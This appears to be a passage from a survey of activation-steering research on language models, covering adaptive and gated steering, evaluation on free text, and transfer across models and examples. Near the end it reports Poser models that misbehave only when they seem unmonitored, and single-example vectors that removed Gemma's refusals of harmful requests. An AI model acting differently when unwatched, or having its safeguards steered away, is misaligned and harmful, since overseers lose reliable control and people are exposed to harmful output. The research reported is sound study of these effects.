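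Some of the gain may come from varying the steering strength by layer rather than from using context. In the main comparison, ordinary steering used the same strength at every layer, while the new rule allowed a different learned strength for each. Activations differ in length between layers, so adjusting the strength for each layer could help on its own.

Hsu and colleagues also replaced the steering vectors with random directions. In Qwen, these scored 32.0% at a fixed strength and 72.4% with a learned variable strength, which is higher than the real vectors scored at a fixed strength. In the other three models, variable strength also greatly improved the random directions' scores, but they stayed below those of the real vectors at a fixed strength. The pattern of strengths can therefore account for much of the improvement. This weakens one of the main reasons for using a steering vector,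 because a successful result no longer shows that the direction represents the behaviour.

The rule is also much more complex. An ordinary vector has one strength to choose, while the rule for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, has about 131,000 numbers to learn. The rule needs complete example answers, which Hsu and colleagues had another language model write for some tasks. But tuning is faster because it doesn't require generating and grading answers at many strengths. For Qwen, tuning took an average of 168 seconds per task instead of 3,623.

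### Steering only when something is wrong

A developer who wants to reduce toxicity has a different problem, because most prompts need no steering at all. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the edit by a gate between 0 and 1. For an ordinary steering vector, the rule is

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

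Each layer has a gate, a small classifier that the researchers trained to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. Its value is close to 1 when an activation resembles those from toxic text. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic.

The next table shows the percentage of toxic answers for difference-in-means vectors. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

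| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Gated strength | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

The gate makes stronger steering practical because neutral text receives little of it. In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Without the gate, the vector also turned a fairy tale about an old man with two sons into a remark about computer code. With the gate, the story continued normally even at twice the steering strength.

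The method requires another set of examples and a classifier at every layer, and it assumes that a straight boundary can separate toxic activations from neutral ones. If the classifier learns nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5 and the method reverts to roughly even steering.

Hsu and colleagues tried this gate on their 11 tasks, and it did about as well as a fixed strength, sometimes worse. They point out that the gate learns to detect when steering is needed, not which strength works best. Unlike in the toxicity test, every test prompt in their tasks needs steering, so detecting when to steer helps little.

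Neither the gate nor Heyman and Vandeputte's rule gives a negative strength when $\alpha$ is positive, so they can leave an anti-steerable input unsteered but can't reverse the vector's direction. Hsu and colleagues' rule can reverse it. They used the rule to make one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative with the same vector. Their accuracy figures don't show how many anti-steerable inputs the rule corrected.

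### A single edit at the last token

Disagreement among the training examples affects both last-token and full steering. Tan and colleagues found anti-steerable inputs while editing only the last token. The thesis repeated the edit at every step but scored only the first token of the answer, so its results apply to a single edit too.

Different starting points also matter for both last-token and full steering, but the consequences may differ in a long answer. If a last-token intervention doesn't change the opening, it can affect the rest only through the cache. Full steering pushes again at later tokens, some of which may be closer to the threshold. For example, an answer to a boastful user might open neutrally whatever the vector does, then reach a sentence that could easily become either praise or criticism.

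Using one strength for all tokens is a problem only with repeated edits. A single edit can still be too strong for one prompt and too weak for another. In principle, an engineer could use any of these rules to set the edit's strength from the activation at the last prompt token. Hsu and colleagues edited every token, so their results don't show how much these rules would improve a single edit.

Adapting the edit to each prompt may help less when only the last prompt token is changed. Bao's input-dependent edit learned nearly the same direction as a fixed vector when it was applied to a few prompt tokens, most of them from the chat template. A toxicity gate would also have to work from the prompt alone, before the model had written anything toxic.

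## Whether results carry over to free text, longer answers and other models

Tan and colleagues scored the model's choice between two letters, but most people want a model to write sentences. A vector that makes a model pick "(A) Yes" may not make it answer yes in free text.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example in which the effect of Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector did not carry over from multiple choice to free text. They instructed Llama 2 7B Chat in a system prompt never to let users change it, added the vector, and asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the question listed a "yes" and a "no" option, the model chose "yes". When they removed the options and kept the same vector, it wrote that it couldn't change its tone without authorisation.

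These are single answers with randomly sampled tokens, so another run might have gone differently. In a second example, a system prompt described the model as farsighted, and the vector was for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. The steered model chose to wait when asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year, but steering had a large effect that was not visible in the answer. At the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, while without steering "immediate" was not among the ten most probable words.

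Pres and colleagues recommend using open-ended prompts, examining probabilities as well as text, measuring all behaviours on one scale, and comparing results with the unsteered model. In their own test, GPT-4 wrote two continuations for each open-ended prompt, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each, on a rescaled axis. The table covers the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model did worst.

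| Method and target | Rise in wanted text | Fall in unwanted text |
|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Intervention*, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

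The corrigibility and myopia vectors made the unwanted text less likely but didn't make the wanted text more likely. The balance still moved in the intended direction because the likelihood of the unwanted text fell more. Pres and colleagues don't say which tokens they edited, though both methods normally steer the whole answer. In this test, the model only scored text written by GPT-4, which may differ from what it would write itself.

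### Freezing the settings before the test

A vector can also seem more effective than it is if a researcher chooses the layer and strength using the same questions used to report the result. Raj (2026) prevents this in *How Far Can You Steer?* by fixing every setting before the final tests. Raj applies Contrastive Activation Addition to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tests seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. When the models write answers, Raj uses full steering, starting at the token from which the model predicts its first word.

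The procedure has four steps:

1. Build the vectors from one set of questions.
2. Choose the layer on a second set, looking only at behaviour.
3. Choose the strength with the largest effect on behaviour among those that keep capability losses within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks.
4. Freeze everything and test both behaviour and capability on new questions.

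Raj steers each behaviour in both directions, which gives 56 cases per budget. A steering strength is within the budget only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy does not fall below that budget. If no strength is both useful and within the budget, Raj leaves the model unsteered.

| Capability budget | Cases with a usable strength | Behaviour and capability both held on new data | Share |
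|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effects on behaviour carried over very well to new questions. Steering changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on the new ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.945. Most of the failures were in capability. At the 1-point capability budget, 23 of the 24 interventions still changed behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

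The shares leave out cases in which no strength qualified. When those are included, only 16% of all 56 cases ended with a working intervention at the strictest budget. Raj notes that some of these failures may come from sampling error. With about 1,500 questions per benchmark, the margin of error can be as large as the budget.

Staying within the budget didn't protect abilities outside the three benchmarks. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

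The vector's direction mattered. Random vectors of the same length, and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, had almost no effect on average. Hsu and colleagues got much better results with random directions, but they had trained the strength at every token to produce the right answers.

Raj also tested sycophancy vectors built from questions about language research on questions about politics, and the reverse. The effect went in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in 9. Where a vector had clearly worked on its own subject, it typically kept a little under half of its effect on the other. Hallucination vectors worked in 7 of 8 cases when tested unchanged on TruthfulQA questions with two options.

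### The same vectors in written answers

For the free-text test, Raj used the settings chosen at the 3-point budget and gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the behaviour, without being told which answers came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
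| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the direction. The refusal vector could make models refuse less but not more. Hallucination rose slightly whichever direction Raj steered, perhaps because any disturbance can make a model less accurate.

The hallucination vectors had already worked on unfamiliar questions in TruthfulQA, so they probably didn't fail because the questions were new. A more likely cause is that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Raj's vectors come from activations at the answer choice, so they may partly represent picking a particular kind of option, which helps only when the prompt offers options.

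When writing full answers, Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to finish within 4,096 tokens, a problem that a one-token test can't detect. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts from the comparison, so the averages leave out some of the worst outputs. Nobody compared the judge's scores with human ratings.

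### Steering summaries

Vectors built from written text avoid the problem of answer letters. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used 100 pairs of texts each for sentiment, toxicity and readability, such as a positive and a negative sentence on the same subject. For topics, they contrasted short descriptions. They took activations at the last token of each text and steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They appear to have steered every generated token, since one variant of the method determines at each new token whether to add the vector.

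Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries in every model size and on every kind of document tested. On news articles, summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama had an average sentiment of −0.08 without steering, on a scale from −1 to 1. A steering strength of 1 raised it to 0.20 and a strength of 2 to 0.79, compared with 0.27 for an instruction to emphasise positive outcomes.

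Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength passed about 2, and by then the summaries were turning into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. When they combined the vector with an instruction to be toxic, moderate strengths were enough to make the summaries toxic, so safety training made this behaviour harder to produce but did not remove it.

The stronger settings also damaged the summaries. The next table shows how a judge model rated summaries steered for readability, on scales from 0 to 1. Negative strengths push towards complex language.

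| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Steering at strengths between −1 and 1 changed the style a great deal with little loss of quality. At a strength of 2, it made the text worse without making it simpler.

Steering for sentiment was more likely to introduce false facts than steering for readability. For example, one news article described criticism of the airline Finnair for flying through Ukrainian airspace. The small Llama model, steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, wrote in its summary that people had praised Finnair for reassuring passengers. This summary would pass a test that measured only sentiment.

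Combining a steering vector with a matching instruction gave the best balance between effect and text quality. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the combination shifted sentiment by about half the scale's maximum at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed about 1.5. Prompting alone kept the quality of the text. It had less effect than steering in small models but matched it in larger ones. The larger models also stayed coherent at steering strengths that made smaller models' text incoherent.

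The scientific papers averaged around 6,000 tokens and their summaries could be up to 300 tokens long, so full steering can work after a long prompt and through several paragraphs. There is much less evidence for brief edits. It comes mainly from Zhu and Zhu's tests of answer format after long reasoning and Bao and colleagues' tests on long arithmetic prompts.

### Traits respond better than identities

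Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each difference-in-means vector from 200 examples, using prompts that asked for the behaviour or its opposite. They added the vector at layer 15 but don't say at which tokens. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, and separately for relevance and coherence.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
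|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for formatting varied widely. Steering could produce double spacing, for example, but often did worse than an instruction at producing capital letters.

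Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. That would fit Meng and colleagues' finding that a model seems to retrieve facts about a subject at the tokens that name it. An instruction to answer as Marie Curie puts her name in the prompt, whereas a steering vector adds no such tokens.

The high scores for personality traits overstate how useful the steered answers were. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, while coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Many steered answers therefore showed the trait but did not stay on the question.

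The ranking of behaviours is also uncertain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, personas and formatting peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. This conflicts with the table, and they don't explain the difference. The most reliable result is that public figures did worst, since it held in both comparisons.

Bas and Novak found hallucination among the easiest behaviours to steer, whereas Raj couldn't control it in written answers. Bas and Novak built their vectors from prompts instead of answer choices, and they didn't limit how much capability the model could lose. Either difference could explain the different results. A judge may also find more hallucination in answers that steering has made incoherent.

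Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well the vector steered. In earlier multiple-choice tests on Llama 2, better-separated examples predicted larger effects. The measure of separation in those tests also accounted for the spread within each group, which Bas and Novak's apparently did not.

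### From one model to another

When researchers say that steering transfers between models, they usually mean that the same method works on each model, using vectors made for that model. A vector from Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so it can't be added to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, which have 3,584. Settings such as the layers steered also differ between models. Raj's procedure selected layers 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, but layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen.

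*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods compress a task shown by worked examples into a single vector and, in their original form, edit the last prompt token. The 11 tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words, and only the next token was scored. The study is the broadest evidence on last-token edits across models, but it doesn't cover longer answers.

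The researchers compared the accuracy the model reached with each vector and no examples to the accuracy the same model reached with five worked examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
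| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the best settings recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. These results are also biased in the methods' favor, because Da Silva and colleagues tried many layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads and reported the best score on the test questions themselves. Raj's procedure would not have allowed this. The task-vector results leave out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 for technical reasons.

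Some of the failures contradict the idea, suggested by Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors, that a few heads carry the task. They needed only ten heads in GPT-J, but in Mistral 7B v0.3 the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Translating from English into another language also tended to need more heads than translating into English.

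Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' designs, including the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and attention type, and found no clear pattern. Further training after pretraining improved function vectors on average but weakened task vectors. Size may help, since task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. An engineer who moves to a new model therefore has to test the method again.

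The summarisation study found much more consistent results across Llama, Qwen and Gemma, probably in part because its targets were less specific. A function vector has to produce one exact word, such as the Spanish for "table", while a sentiment vector can succeed by changing the tone in many different ways.

### From one example to many

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2025) reports several vectors that were each trained on a single example and also worked on others. This may be surprising, given how much even vectors built from hundreds of examples can vary.

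The first test used one of the Poser models, which misbehave only when they seem to be unmonitored. On new prompts where the model behaved well, adding the best vector switched 93.4% of choices to the harmful action. On prompts where the model misbehaved, subtracting it switched 83.4% to the harmless one. Most choices stayed the same when the vector pushed toward what the model already did. Subtracting it where the model behaved well changed 1.1% of choices, and adding it where the model misbehaved changed 15.9%. However, the model only had to choose between two options.

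The second test used written answers. The researchers trained 24 vectors, each on one example, to stop Gemma 2 2B from refusing harmful requests. The best one worked on nearly all the requests in a standard test set, but only a few of the 24 worked well. In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained one vector and used a handful of separate prompts to check it and adjust its strength. It worked almost as well as the best Gemma vector, which suggests that a small check can catch many bad vectors before use. Starting the answer with compliant words, without a vector, was far less effective, so the vector must have done more than change how the answer began.

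The third test was less successful. If someone begins Gemma's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to write "Just kidding!" and correct it. Steering removed such phrases, but the model still switched to the truth and never continued with the false information. A difference-in-means vector gave the same result.

Vectors of this kind can also generalise further than intended. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, a vector trained to make a model write one piece of harmful code also made the model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.
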